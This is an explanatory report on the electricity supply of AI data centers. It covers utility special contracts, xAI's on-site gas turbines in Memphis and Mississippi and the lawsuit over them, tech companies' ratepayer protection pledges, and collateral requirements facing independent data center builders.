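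*In the Dark* (Glaser Schoff, Havumaki and Whited, 2026), a study by the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics for two environmental groups, examined how Entergy's Mississippi subsidiary has used the law to serve Amazon and other companies. It found $3.9 billion of planned gas and solar plants tied to data centers, equal to about 84 percent of the subsidiary's existing rate base. It estimated that households had paid about $38 million toward data center investments by March 2026 and would have paid $74 million by the end of the year.

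Entergy says that Amazon pays the full cost of extending service to its sites and that other customers benefit overall. It claims $1.3 billion in savings from building new plants before construction costs rise further, and $700 million from burning less fuel in more efficient plants. It also says that revenue from Amazon will pay for $300 million of grid improvements. Entergy Mississippi's chief executive, Haley Fisackerly, accepts that rates will rise but says they will rise less with the data centers than without them. Fisackerly has also claimed that charging customers during construction saves about $400 million in financing costs.

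Glaser Schoff and colleagues found no public calculations behind Entergy's estimates of the data centers' benefits. Those calculations matter for the $1.3 billion saving because building a plant early saves money only if the utility would have built it later anyway. If Entergy needed the plant only because of Amazon, a fair estimate of rates without Amazon would exclude the plant's entire cost, and the saving would disappear.

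The $38 million is what households paid toward these investments, before subtracting any benefit they received from Amazon's payments. The commission has confirmed that one or more customers made confidential contributions, which Entergy excluded from the amount on which it earns a return. An Entergy witness testified that rates would have gone up in 2026 without revenue from large customers. Neither the study nor Entergy has shown whether households are losing or gaining money overall.

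The study recommends contracts of at least 15 years, with exit fees based on the remaining cost of the equipment. It also recommends letters of credit, surety bonds or cash over a parent company's guarantee, which may be hard to collect if the parent is in financial trouble. Meta is financially strong today, but Louisiana's customers will be relying partly on its guarantee for 15 years.

### What a very large buyer gains

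A special contract lets a buyer of Meta's size ask for much more than a published tariff offers. The buyer can ask the utility to build power plants to fit the buyer's schedule and, in Louisiana, to do so without competitive bidding. The buyer can also keep its demand secret from competitors and negotiate its guarantee and exit terms privately, whereas AEP Ohio publishes the conditions a guarantor must meet. In Mississippi, the law protects the agreement from later commissions.

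A lower price may be the least important of these advantages. Entergy says Meta will pay a rate from the utility's standard schedule for its second site, and Meta has offered hundreds of millions of dollars beyond its original commitments. For a company trying to build frontier compute quickly, several gigawatts of new plants may be worth more than a discount. A smaller AI developer or independent builder could pay the same rate and still be unable to get a utility to build $3 billion of plants, because it would have neither enough demand to use their output nor a parent company able to guarantee the payments.

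## xAI in Memphis: building power plants on site

A company that doesn't want to wait for a utility's power plants, or accept its terms, can generate its own electricity. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the generators are on the customer's side of the electricity meter. The best-known example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which develops the Grok chatbot and has been part of SpaceX since February 2026. It used gas turbines to open two very large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, before the grid could supply them.

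### Opening with 8 megawatts

xAI opened the first one, Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory in July 2024. Tom’s Hardware reports that the grid could supply only 8 megawatts at the time, while the site's 100,000 AI chips needed about 155. The local utility raised the supply to 50 megawatts over the summer by upgrading a substation. For the rest, xAI rented gas turbines and used 34 truck-mounted engine systems, according to Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*.

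The first 150 megawatts of permanent service required a new substation. xAI paid for it, though Fortune (2025) does not give the price. The substation was running by May 1, 2025. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) reports that xAI had also installed 150 megawatts of batteries to get through outages and reduce its demand at peak times. About half of the turbines stayed in use while xAI waited for a second substation, due that fall.

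xAI brought its first cluster of chips online in 122 days, compared with about two years for a typical new 100-megawatt data center, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The turbines account for only part of the time saved, because xAI also reused a factory. They saved roughly ten months, the time between the data center's opening and the first new substation.

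### 69 turbines in Mississippi

xAI put the Colossus 2 data center in Memphis and its power plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on a former Duke Energy site. Mississippi's environmental regulator agreed in July 2025 that turbines on trailers needed no air permit if each stayed 12 months or less. The first cluster at Colossus 2 took 91 days.

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists every temporary turbine and its arrival date. xAI had 18 by the end of August 2025, 27 by January 2026 and 69 by mid-July. Those 69 turbines, installed in less than a year, have a combined rating of 1,776 megawatts, nearly four fifths of the capacity that Entergy's first three plants for Meta will have.

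In March 2026 the state approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines, totaling 1.2 gigawatts, but supply problems delayed some of them. The July order therefore lets 13 of the temporary turbines, all with advanced pollution controls, run past their original deadlines until December 31. xAI had removed 11 others by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026). The order allows the remaining 58 to operate into December 2026, and 42 of those until dates between March and July 2027.

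The civil rights organization NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that xAI had built a power plant without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. That is nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a full federal review. The estimate, like the threshold, assumes that the turbines run at full power all year, so actual emissions may be lower. xAI added 26 more turbines after the end of April. Residents have also sued over the noise, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

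The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's case. It argued that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. The court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's motion, ruling that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state regulator's opinion does not bind the court. The case is continuing.

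The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the fines could reach about $100 million a month. SpaceX receives $1.25 billion a month from one customer, the AI developer Anthropic, for computing at the two sites, so an order to shut down the turbines would be a much greater threat than the fines. xAI is still expanding, and Musk said in the fall that two more data centers in Southaven would open by the end of the year (Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

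### On-site and grid power compared

Pandey and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, collected prices and delivery times for the main types of generator at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Turbines adapted from jet engines | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months |
| Industrial gas turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months |

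A complete power plant for a data center with no grid connection costs much more. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates the cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or $5,000 per kilowatt. By comparison, Entergy's first three plants for Meta cost about $1,400 per kilowatt by the lower estimate, excluding transmission lines, and Meta can pay for them over 15 years.

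Part of the difference is probably the need for backup. The American grid delivers power 99.93 percent of the time, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. A data center that is off the grid has to buy spare generators to come close to that reliability, while a grid shares its reserves among millions of customers.

Small generators also burn more fuel per megawatt-hour. A large modern gas plant uses its exhaust heat to generate more power and turns over 60 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity. A small turbine that doesn't reuse its exhaust heat converts roughly 35 percent. At an illustrative gas price of $4 per million British thermal units, fuel costs about $39 per megawatt-hour for the small turbine and $23 for the large plant.

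On-site power isn't always quick. xAI avoided the wait for equipment by renting turbines, and Mississippi let it start without a permit. A builder that has to order new turbines could wait up to three years, and an air permit can take a year or more. On-site power would still arrive before a new connection from AEP Ohio, which estimates late 2031 or 2033, but it would save little time where the grid has room.

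### What an earlier opening is worth

Suppose a 500-megawatt data center runs at an average of 425 megawatts. If on-site power costs $112 per megawatt-hour, the top of the range Prabhakar gives for small turbines, and grid power costs the hypothetical 5 cents a kilowatt-hour used earlier, the site pays an extra $231 million a year. (This overstates the difference, because the 5 cents leaves out charges for wires and capacity.)

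Pandey and colleagues estimated that an AI data center earns $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At the lower figure, the site would earn $5 billion a year, so 17 days of revenue would cover a year of more expensive power. But most of that revenue pays for chips, buildings and staff. If those cost $8 billion a year per gigawatt, an illustrative figure, the site would have $1 billion a year left and would need to open about 12 weeks early to cover each year of on-site power.

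A harder test assumes that the builder buys a power plant, uses it for two years until the grid connection arrives, and then scraps it. At $5 billion per gigawatt, the plant would cost $2.5 billion. The figures below also assume that its fuel and upkeep cost about as much as grid electricity would have.

| Yearly revenue per gigawatt | Revenue from two extra years | Left after chips, buildings and staff | Left after the power plant |
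|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion | –$0.5 billion |
| $12 billion | $12 billion | $4 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion | $39.5 billion |

At 2025 rental prices for computing, building a power plant on site was a close decision unless the builder could keep the plant as backup or sell it. Those prices have since risen sharply. SemiAnalysis now reports that large amounts of computing available soon can rent for up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, a price at which almost any power plant would pay for itself.

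Anthropic's contract supports the claim that prices are well above the 2025 estimate. Anthropic is paying $15 billion a year for about 325,000 chips. If each chip used as much power as the first chips in Memphis, they would need about 500 megawatts, which implies a price of $30 billion a year per gigawatt. Newer chips generally use more power, so the true price per gigawatt is probably lower. After the first three months, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so a builder can't count on such prices for the life of a power plant.

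Holbrook and colleagues go further and say an AI developer can earn back the cost of a power plant in 20 days. That figure is based on revenue of $100 billion a year per gigawatt from selling access to AI models, and it holds only if the developer can sell all of its capacity at that price. A builder that only rents out computing capacity would earn much less.

These prices help explain why on-site power has spread well beyond xAI. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders for AI data centers, including projects for Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Only about 3 gigawatts of American computing capacity will run on on-site power by the end of 2026, so most of these projects are still unproven.

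### Data centers beside existing power plants

A data center can also avoid the wait for new lines by connecting directly to an existing power plant. In March 2024 Amazon paid Talen Energy, the main owner of the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, $650 million for a data center campus beside the plant. Amazon planned to take up to 960 megawatts of the plant's electricity before it reached the public grid. PJM asked FERC to approve an amended connection agreement that would raise the amount from 300 to 480 megawatts.

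Two utility companies, Exelon and AEP, objected that Amazon would use the transmission network without paying for it. Talen replied that the data center would not draw power from the grid, so it should not pay for delivery. But Holbrook and colleagues explain that a data center connected to a plant on the grid still benefits from the grid's other generators, which help keep the frequency steady. That doesn't necessarily mean the data center should pay as much as a customer that gets all its power over the network.

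Exelon and AEP estimated that the deal could shift up to $140 million a year in costs onto other customers. Talen disputed the estimate. At AEP Ohio's current price, a 480-megawatt customer would pay about $39 million a year for transmission, so $140 million looks high for the network charges alone.

The companies also argued about everyone else losing the reactor's output. A data center that takes 480 megawatts from an existing plant leaves the region just as short of power as one that takes the same amount from the grid. The data center drawing from the plant may cause the shortage sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for new lines.

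FERC rejected the agreement 2–1 in November 2024, on the narrow ground that PJM had not justified departing from its standard terms. In June 2025 Amazon and Talen announced a larger deal, for 1,920 megawatts through 2042, with delivery over the public grid. Amazon had first tried to avoid an arrangement with transmission charges, but it was willing to accept one.

On December 18, 2025, FERC ruled that PJM's rules for such sites were unreasonable because they were unclear, and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. For example, a 1,000-megawatt data center beside a power plant could reserve only 250 megawatts from the grid and pay for that amount. If the plant failed, the data center would have to cut its use to 250 megawatts or find another source on site. PJM must also offer service that it can interrupt, either as a permanent arrangement or only until it finishes the necessary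 upgrades.

This is a sensible compromise on the cost of lines, because the network doesn't have to provide the 750 megawatts that a customer gives up its claim to. But it doesn't replace the power that the plant used to send to everyone else. Texas has dealt with that problem more directly. In May 2026, its regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant and a 760-megawatt data center in Freestone County. When the grid operator calls on them, the data center must cut its use or switch to backup, and the plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes.

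### What on-site power does to household bills

Households don't pay for new lines or power plants to serve a data center that stays off the grid, but the data center also doesn't help pay for the existing ones. If the data center in the first section's example generated its own power, household bills would stay the same. Connecting it to the grid would cut each household's yearly bill by $28 to $100 if the grid had spare capacity, and raise it by $100 to $188 if the utility had to build a power plant.

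Households may still pay indirectly, because data centers compete with utilities for turbines and gas. If all 75 gigawatts of generators on order ran at full power with the efficiency of small turbines, they would burn nearly a fifth as much gas as the United States used in 2025. The real amount will be much lower, since many generators are spares and some are more efficient. Even so, a higher gas price would raise heating and electricity bills, including for people whose utility serves no data centers.

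### Who can finance a private power plant

On-site power lets a builder avoid a utility's collateral rules, but it takes far more money. In Ohio, a customer without the required ratings and cash must post about $188 million in collateral for a 500-megawatt site, while a private power plant for a site that size would cost about $2.5 billion. Holbrook and colleagues describe a further obstacle for small developers. Lenders want a tenant with good credit before they lend, tenants want a credible opening date, and the developer can't offer that date until it has paid deposits on equipment.

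xAI probably paid for its plant with investors' money. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, so it couldn't have covered construction on this scale from its own earnings. SpaceX then raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public in June 2026. It plans to buy another $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, The Decoder reports.

A data center's builder can avoid most of the upfront cost of on-site power by buying power under a long contract from a company such as VoltaGrid, which builds and runs the generators itself. But if the builder stopped paying, VoltaGrid's investors would be left with expensive equipment, as a utility's other customers would be, so they also have reason to want a financially strong tenant or a guarantee.

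## Technology companies' promises to pay for their own power

xAI paid for its own turbines in Memphis because the grid could not supply it in time. In early 2026 it joined most of the other large AI companies in promising to pay for whatever utilities build on their behalf as well. The best-known promise, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, commits the companies to pay the full cost of their data centers' power "no matter what." The pledge has no enforcement mechanism, so its value to households depends on how much of it ends up in contracts and tariffs, and the companies have fought some of those.

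### The companies' own commitments

Microsoft announced its commitments on January 13, 2026, hours after President Trump urged technology companies not to raise Americans' costs (Plautz, 2026, *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*). In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft promises to ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers, including new equipment. It also promises to contract for electricity in advance and keep paying for the substations and transmission improvements that its expansion requires. The commitment applies to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, which seems to exclude buildings it rents.

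OpenAI's *Stargate Community* similarly commits the company to "paying our own way on energy" for Stargate, its program of very large data centers. The method varies by site. One project might pay for its own power plants and batteries, and another for additions to the utility's system.

Anthropic's promise, from February, is the most specific. *Covering electricity price increases* commits the company to pay for all the grid upgrades that connect its data centers, including any share other customers would normally pay. Anthropic will also try to bring enough new generation online to match its demand. Until that generation is running, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises other customers' electricity prices, and will cover the increase.

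That last cost can far exceed a company's own bill. In the invented region used to explain PJM's auction, 3,000 megawatts of new data centers paid $219 million a year for capacity and raised everyone else's costs by $3.65 billion. A company responsible for a sixth of the new demand would pay $36.5 million for its own capacity and could owe another $608 million under a promise like Anthropic's.

Anthropic could also owe nothing, depending on how the price increase is estimated, which its commitment does not specify. In PJM's July 2026 auction the price was at its cap, and removing a single 500-megawatt data center would almost certainly have left it there. An expert who compared the auction with and without that data center would then find no price increase to cover.

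Anthropic's commitment also has a large gap because it directly covers only data centers the company develops with partners for its own use. Anthropic is still "exploring" what to do about capacity it leases in existing data centers, which probably includes the $1.25 billion of computing it buys each month from SpaceX in Memphis.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Trump announced the pledge in the State of the Union address on February 24. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, reported at the time that Anthropic's promise resembled a draft the White House was already discussing with companies. However, Anthropic is not on the White House's list of signers.

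The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) has five parts. Two concern local jobs and the use of backup generators in emergencies. In the other three, the companies promise to:

- pay the full cost of the generation they need, from "new or otherwise additive power plants";
- pay for all new power delivery upgrades their data centers require, including "adequate network upgrade costs";
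- negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not they use the power.

Taken literally, the promise on delivery upgrades goes well beyond Virginia's order, which makes data centers pay up front only for the equipment that connects them to the main network. In the Virginia example, a company that kept the pledge would pay for the $400 million regional line as well as its own $200 million substation and line. However, a company could argue that the word "adequate" in the pledge allows it to pay less.

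The promise on generation is also loose. The law firm McDermott's *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers* points out that companies could meet it by building plants on site, buying power under contract or using virtual power purchase agreements. In a virtual agreement, the company guarantees a power plant a price for its electricity but doesn't take any of that electricity. The plant could be in another region, where it wouldn't relieve a shortage near the data center.

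| Promise | Grid equipment | New generation | Unused capacity | Higher prices for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January | Pays for substations and transmission improvements | Works with utilities to add supply | No specific promise | General promise not to raise them |
| OpenAI | Depends on the site | Depends on the site | No specific promise | General promise not to raise them |
| Anthropic, February | Pays for all connection upgrades | Aims to match its demand | No specific promise | Covers the estimated increase |
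| White House pledge, March | Pays for all delivery upgrades | Pays the full cost | Pays whether or not it uses the power | General promise to prevent increases |

None of the four commitments sets a contract length or an amount of collateral, the terms that determine whether a utility can collect payment if a project fails.

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs. But the proclamation sets no penalty for breaking the guarantee and leaves the companies to negotiate their rates "voluntarily."

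In July the administration extended the pledge to governors, utilities and data center developers. In *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, Boak and Daly (2026) counted 23 governors and at least 187 companies, and called the pledge nonbinding. On its *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* website, the White House now claims more than 300 organizations, including utilities and cooperatives that deliver about 80 percent of the power sold to American homes and businesses. It presents the expansion as an answer to skeptics who doubted that anyone could enforce the pledge.

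The governors' promise is weak. They agreed to act only "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions," and state commissions, not governors, approve electricity rates. In Georgia and Louisiana, whose governors both signed, voters elect the commissioners. The governor of Virginia, whose administration fought for direct charges on data centers, is not among the signers. Democratic governors said the White House had not contacted them, according to Guillén (2026), in *Trump expands data center power price pledge*.

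Congress has not made the pledge binding either. The Ratepayer Protection Act would direct states to consider a standard under which data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and grid upgrades they need. The version that passed committee also calls for upfront financial assurances, according to the Office of Rep. Julie Fedorchak's *Fedorchak Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026). States would have two years to decide and could reject the standard. The House passed the bill 417–3, but a procedural vote in the Senate on September 30 fell three votes short of the 60 needed, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called the bill "toothless" and wanted mandatory payments.

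### From promises to tariffs

OpenAI gives three examples of its efforts, though its partners are doing most of the work. In Wisconsin, the companies developing its site will cover all of the investment in power infrastructure through a special rate. In Texas, SB Energy plans to build enough generation and storage to supply most of the power for a site in Milam County. In Michigan, the utility DTE will supply the site from its existing plants and a new battery that the project pays for. A battery stores electricity but doesn't generate any, so the Michigan plan doesn't fit the pledge's wording about new power plants. The plan could still benefit households if DTE has spare capacity.

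Microsoft has gone furthest toward a promise that a regulator could enforce. In May 2026 it asked Nevada's utility commission to adopt a Ratepayer Protection Tariff for large customers of NV Energy, the state's main utility. Microsoft already owns land for a data center in NV Energy's territory.

Under the tariff, according to Utility Dive, NV Energy would list every substation, line and power plant it needs for a particular customer and split each cost in two. The customer would pay for the part that serves its project, either up front or in installments. If the rest benefited the wider system, the commission could let NV Energy recover it from all its customers. The customer would also pay toward the existing grid, and a public ledger would track spending on each project, according to Energy Central's *Has Microsoft cracked the ratepayer protection code?*.

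If the $600 million of equipment in the Virginia example were in Nevada, and the commission decided that a quarter of the regional line helped other customers, the data center would pay $500 million and NV Energy's customers as a whole could pay $100 million. If the data center left before it finished paying, it would owe an exit charge for the rest. This would protect other customers better than a Virginia contract, which can end after 14 years with most of a shared line's cost still unpaid. The protection would still depend on the data center's ability to pay, and much of the dispute would shift to how much of each line benefits everyone.

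The proposal also includes a 60-day review for projects that the developer pays for entirely up front, if the utility doesn't seek to recover any of the cost from other customers. In June, the commission still had to model the tariff's effects and take public comment before deciding whether to adopt it.

In August, NV Energy sued Tract, an independent developer planning two campuses near Reno that would together draw more than 2 gigawatts. CBS News' *Nevada energy company sues data center in first-of-its-kind fight* reports that the utility accused Tract of trying to pass the cost of expansion on to consumers. The tariff is supposed to prevent this kind of dispute. Tract is not on the White House's list of signers, but signing would not have settled who owed what.

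### Raising rivals' costs

It is odd for a customer to ask for higher prices. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman offered one possible explanation in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), which showed that a large firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule hurts its competitors more. When the competitors produce less or charge more, the large firm can raise its own price or take some of their customers. It doesn't have to take losses first or drive anyone out of business, as it might in a price war. Oliver Williamson had similarly argued in 1968 that large, mechanized coal mines could gain from a high industry-wide wage because small mines needed more labor for each ton.

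The strategy is profitable if the market price rises by more than the large firm's own cost per unit. For that, rivals must supply enough of the market to affect the price, and the rule must either make additional output more expensive or prevent some of it. Buyers also must not be able to switch easily to suppliers the rule doesn't cover. A rule in one state therefore works poorly, because AI computing can usually move to another state.

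At the loan rates used for Virginia, the gain might be small. If a 250-megawatt data center has to pay up front for its $200 million substation and line, instead of sharing the cost through rates, its first-year cost rises by about $18 million when it borrows at 5 percent and $25 million when it borrows at 10 percent. If builders that borrow at 10 percent set the market price of computing and pass on the full $25 million, a company that borrows at 5 percent can charge the same increase and come out $7 million ahead. If they pass on less than about 73 percent, that company loses money on the change.

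Builders probably can't pass on much of the cost at the moment. Computing is so scarce that its price depends mostly on what buyers will pay, so a small increase in builders' costs would hardly change it. The rule would benefit the stronger company only if it stopped some weaker builders from building at all, though it wouldn't need to stop many. At the 2025 price of $10 billion a year per gigawatt, the 250-megawatt site earns $2.5 billion a year, so a rise of less than 1 percent in rental prices would cover the stronger company's $18 million.

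### Testing the theory against the record

The best evidence for the theory is that the richest companies keep offering to pay up front, which weaker rivals may be unable to do. Microsoft's Nevada proposal would give developers that pay up front a faster review. Amazon asked for much the same arrangement in Virginia.

But when regulators proposed terms that would have hurt weaker builders most, the same companies resisted. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed Ohio's tariff, even though it exempted the strongest companies from posting collateral, and they proposed milder terms that would have helped small builders too. In Virginia, Microsoft preserved its right to challenge the order on upfront payments. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals should have welcomed the tariff and the order.

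The fight over the federal bill also counts against the theory. The June version covered any project needing at least 100 megawatts. The Data Center Coalition endorsed it, while manufacturers asked Congress to leave them out, according to Argus Media's *House committee advances data center power bill* (2026). In July the committee narrowed the bill to data centers, and the coalition objected that this singled out its industry. Davidson (2026) reported the next day in *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act* that Microsoft and Google had endorsed the earlier version and had not publicly changed their positions.

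Steelmakers don't compete with data center companies for AI customers, and the narrower bill still covered independent builders and would have raised their costs as much as the June version. The coalition's objection makes more sense if its members were worried about their own costs and about being treated worse than other industries. The objection is only indirect evidence about the hyperscalers, because the coalition also speaks for other data center companies.

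Several of the companies supposedly harmed have also signed the pledge, including CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius. Their signatures are weak evidence against the claim of harm, because signing is free. A stronger objection is that some of the original signers rely on independent builders. If a rule raised costs for the companies developing OpenAI's sites in Wisconsin, Michigan and Texas, OpenAI would probably pay more for its computing.

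### Public anger and faster approval

A simpler explanation is that the companies need public consent to keep building. Microsoft gave this reason itself, writing that it would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic" to ask the public to pay more for AI's electricity. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) called the January promise an attempt to head off customer anger. Trump expanded the pledge in July because voters were still angry, with the midterm elections a few months away. That same week, the leading Democrat in Florida's race for governor called for a moratorium on data centers.

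A moratorium or a long permit fight would cost these companies far more than keeping their promises. In PJM, buying new generation for a 500-megawatt data center at the maximum average price would cost about $39 million a year more than buying ordinary capacity, or $585 million over 15 years. On the cautious assumptions used for Memphis, a site that size has about $1 billion a year left after paying for chips, buildings and staff. If the promise to buy new generation got the site open seven months earlier, the money earned in those months would cover the extra cost for all 15 years.

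Meta's offer to cover $331 million of Entergy's costs in Louisiana fits this explanation well. Meta made the offer when the state commission had not yet approved seven more power plants for Meta's campus.

Public pressure also explains why the companies resisted in Ohio and Virginia, which the theory of raising rivals' costs does not. A company that needs approval has reason to make generous promises in general terms and to bargain hard over minimum payments and upfront charges. But a company that pays for speed can still put weaker competitors at a disadvantage without meaning to. If Nevada adopts the 60-day review that Microsoft proposed, a builder that can only afford to pay in installments may wait longer for power than Microsoft does.

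## Independent data center builders and the need for security

By March 2025, DC BLOX, an independent builder of data centers in the southeastern United States, had paused a planned project in South Carolina because of the money it would have to pay up front. Some of its sites are meant for a single hyperscaler that has not yet signed a lease. Bill Thomson, a vice president at the company, told Huq (2025), a reporter for the energy news service Platts, that utilities wanted payment for substations and lines, plus a promise to start paying for a certain amount of power on a given date. Thomson said this was "too much risk for our financiers to take on."

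Huq also interviewed Etienne Snyman, vice president for power at Applied Digital, which owns a large data center in North Dakota. Snyman said that hyperscalers can carry these risks more easily because of their huge balance sheets, while smaller companies have to ask their tenants for guarantees or letters of credit. Kelly Morgan, an analyst at S&P Global, gave the example of a company that has to reserve 280 megawatts and start paying for it. Morgan called this almost normal for Microsoft or Amazon but "pretty much undoable" for most smaller companies, and thought the requirement might widen the gap between the two groups.

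These interviews show that upfront costs stopped at least one project, but not how often this happens. Two of the three interviewees worked for companies that would benefit from easier terms, and none said how large the payments were. The interviews also can't show whether the South Carolina project would have found a tenant, and if it wouldn't have, the utility's terms worked as intended.

It is unclear whether DC BLOX has revived the project. Applied Digital has kept growing. In January 2025, the investment firm Macquarie agreed to put $5 billion into its data centers. In June 2026, Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of bonds to finance a site for CoreWeave. Rating agencies rated the bonds junk, meaning they saw a substantial risk of default, but Applied Digital paid only 7 percent interest, down from 10 percent the previous November, according to Stan (2026), in *CoreWeave borrowing costs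 drop from 10% to 7% in six months*. A smaller builder can evidently raise this much money if it has a rich investor and a tenant.

### Who commits first

Thomson also described a problem of timing, which a hyperscaler building for itself doesn't have:

1. The utility won't reserve power or start construction until the builder signs a long contract and posts security.
2. A hyperscaler won't negotiate a lease until the builder can guarantee power by a certain date.
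3. A lender won't provide money for the security until a tenant with good credit has signed a lease.

The builder usually has to commit first and accept a loss if the other parties don't follow. Thomson said builders have to make their commitments to the utility "before having a contract" with a tenant. AEP Ohio's deadlines for signing and posting collateral give a builder about three months to find both a tenant and a lender.

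Lenders are cautious because a project without a tenant may fail. Suppose a builder asks a bank to guarantee the $188 million of collateral for a 500-megawatt site in Ohio that has no tenant, and the project has a 30 percent chance of failing during the six years before it gets power. The bank would have to charge about 6 percent a year just to cover its expected losses. Banks rarely issue guarantees on such terms and are more likely to refuse or to ask for cash to back the whole amount, in which case the builder might as well give the cash to the utility.

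### Forms of security and what they cost

The form of the security determines how quickly and reliably the utility gets its money if the builder fails. Cash is the safest. A letter of credit is nearly as good, because a bank promises to pay the utility on demand and then must recover the money from the builder. A surety bond is a similar promise from an insurer, but the insurer usually examines the claim before paying and may dispute it.

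A parent company's guarantee involves no bank fee, but it is only as reliable as the parent's finances. A tenant can also guarantee the builder's payments to the utility, but AEP Ohio accepts guarantees only from a parent or affiliate that passes the utility's tests. Even a builder with Google as its tenant would need to provide cash or a letter of credit there.

Tri-State, a power cooperative in the western United States, compared 11 tariffs for large users. *Utilities adopt large load tariffs* (Jaffe, 2025) reports that those tariffs required security averaging seven years of minimum payments, in cash or a letter of credit. Ohio's formula comes to a little over five years for the 500-megawatt site, which is below the average. Tri-State itself proposed security of $2.7 million per megawatt, or $1.35 billion for a site that size. FERC rejected the proposal because it also covered retail sales,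 and Tri-State said it would file a revised version.

Banks usually base the fee for a letter of credit on the margin they would charge the same customer on a loan. Anthropic's $15 billion credit line indicates what strong borrowers pay. Its margin would be 0.75 percentage points with an A rating and 1.25 with the lowest investment-grade rating, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic能拿下“股市最大IPO”，却未必能有“债市投资级”* (董, 2026). CoreWeave pays a margin of 5.5 points on one $2.6 billion loan. Its unsecured bonds, which give investors no claim on particular chips or contracts, yielded about 16 percent in October 2026, according to *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* (Burns, 2026).

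The table applies these rates to the $188 million of collateral in Ohio. The real fees could differ, and a cash deposit might earn some interest.

| How the builder provides the security | Cost per year | Cost over six years before power arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of credit at 0.75 percent | $1.4 million | $8 million |
| Letter of credit at 1.25 percent | $2.4 million | $14 million |
| Letter of credit at 5.5 percent | $10 million | $62 million |
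| Cash borrowed at 16 percent | $30 million | $180 million |

Even $30 million a year is small compared with the $5 billion or more that a 500-megawatt AI data center can earn. But the builder has to pay it for years before the site earns anything. If the project fails, the builder can also lose the $188 million itself.

### Who passes the credit test

To avoid posting any collateral, a customer of AEP Ohio needs ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and plenty of cash. The table below gives S&P's ratings unless otherwise noted. The ratings of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle come from Quirke's *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (2026), and CoreWeave's comes from AllMind's *CoreWeave outlook revised to positive by S&P, B+ rating affirmed*.

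| Company | Credit rating | Passes an A- test? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | Yes |
| Alphabet (Google) | AA+ | Yes |
| Amazon | AA | Yes |
| Meta | AA- (late 2025) | Yes, unless downgraded since |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | BBB; Baa1 from Moody's | No |
| Oracle | BBB- | No |
| Anthropic | BB+ from KBRA, a smaller agency | No |
| CoreWeave | B+ | No |
| Applied Digital | Junk rating on its June 2026 bonds | No |
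| OpenAI | Seeking an investment-grade rating in September 2026 | No |

Ratings of BBB- or higher are investment grade, and lower ratings are junk. The test therefore excludes some companies that most lenders consider fairly safe. SpaceX misses it by one step at Moody's and two at S&P, based on ratings Reuters reported in June 2026.

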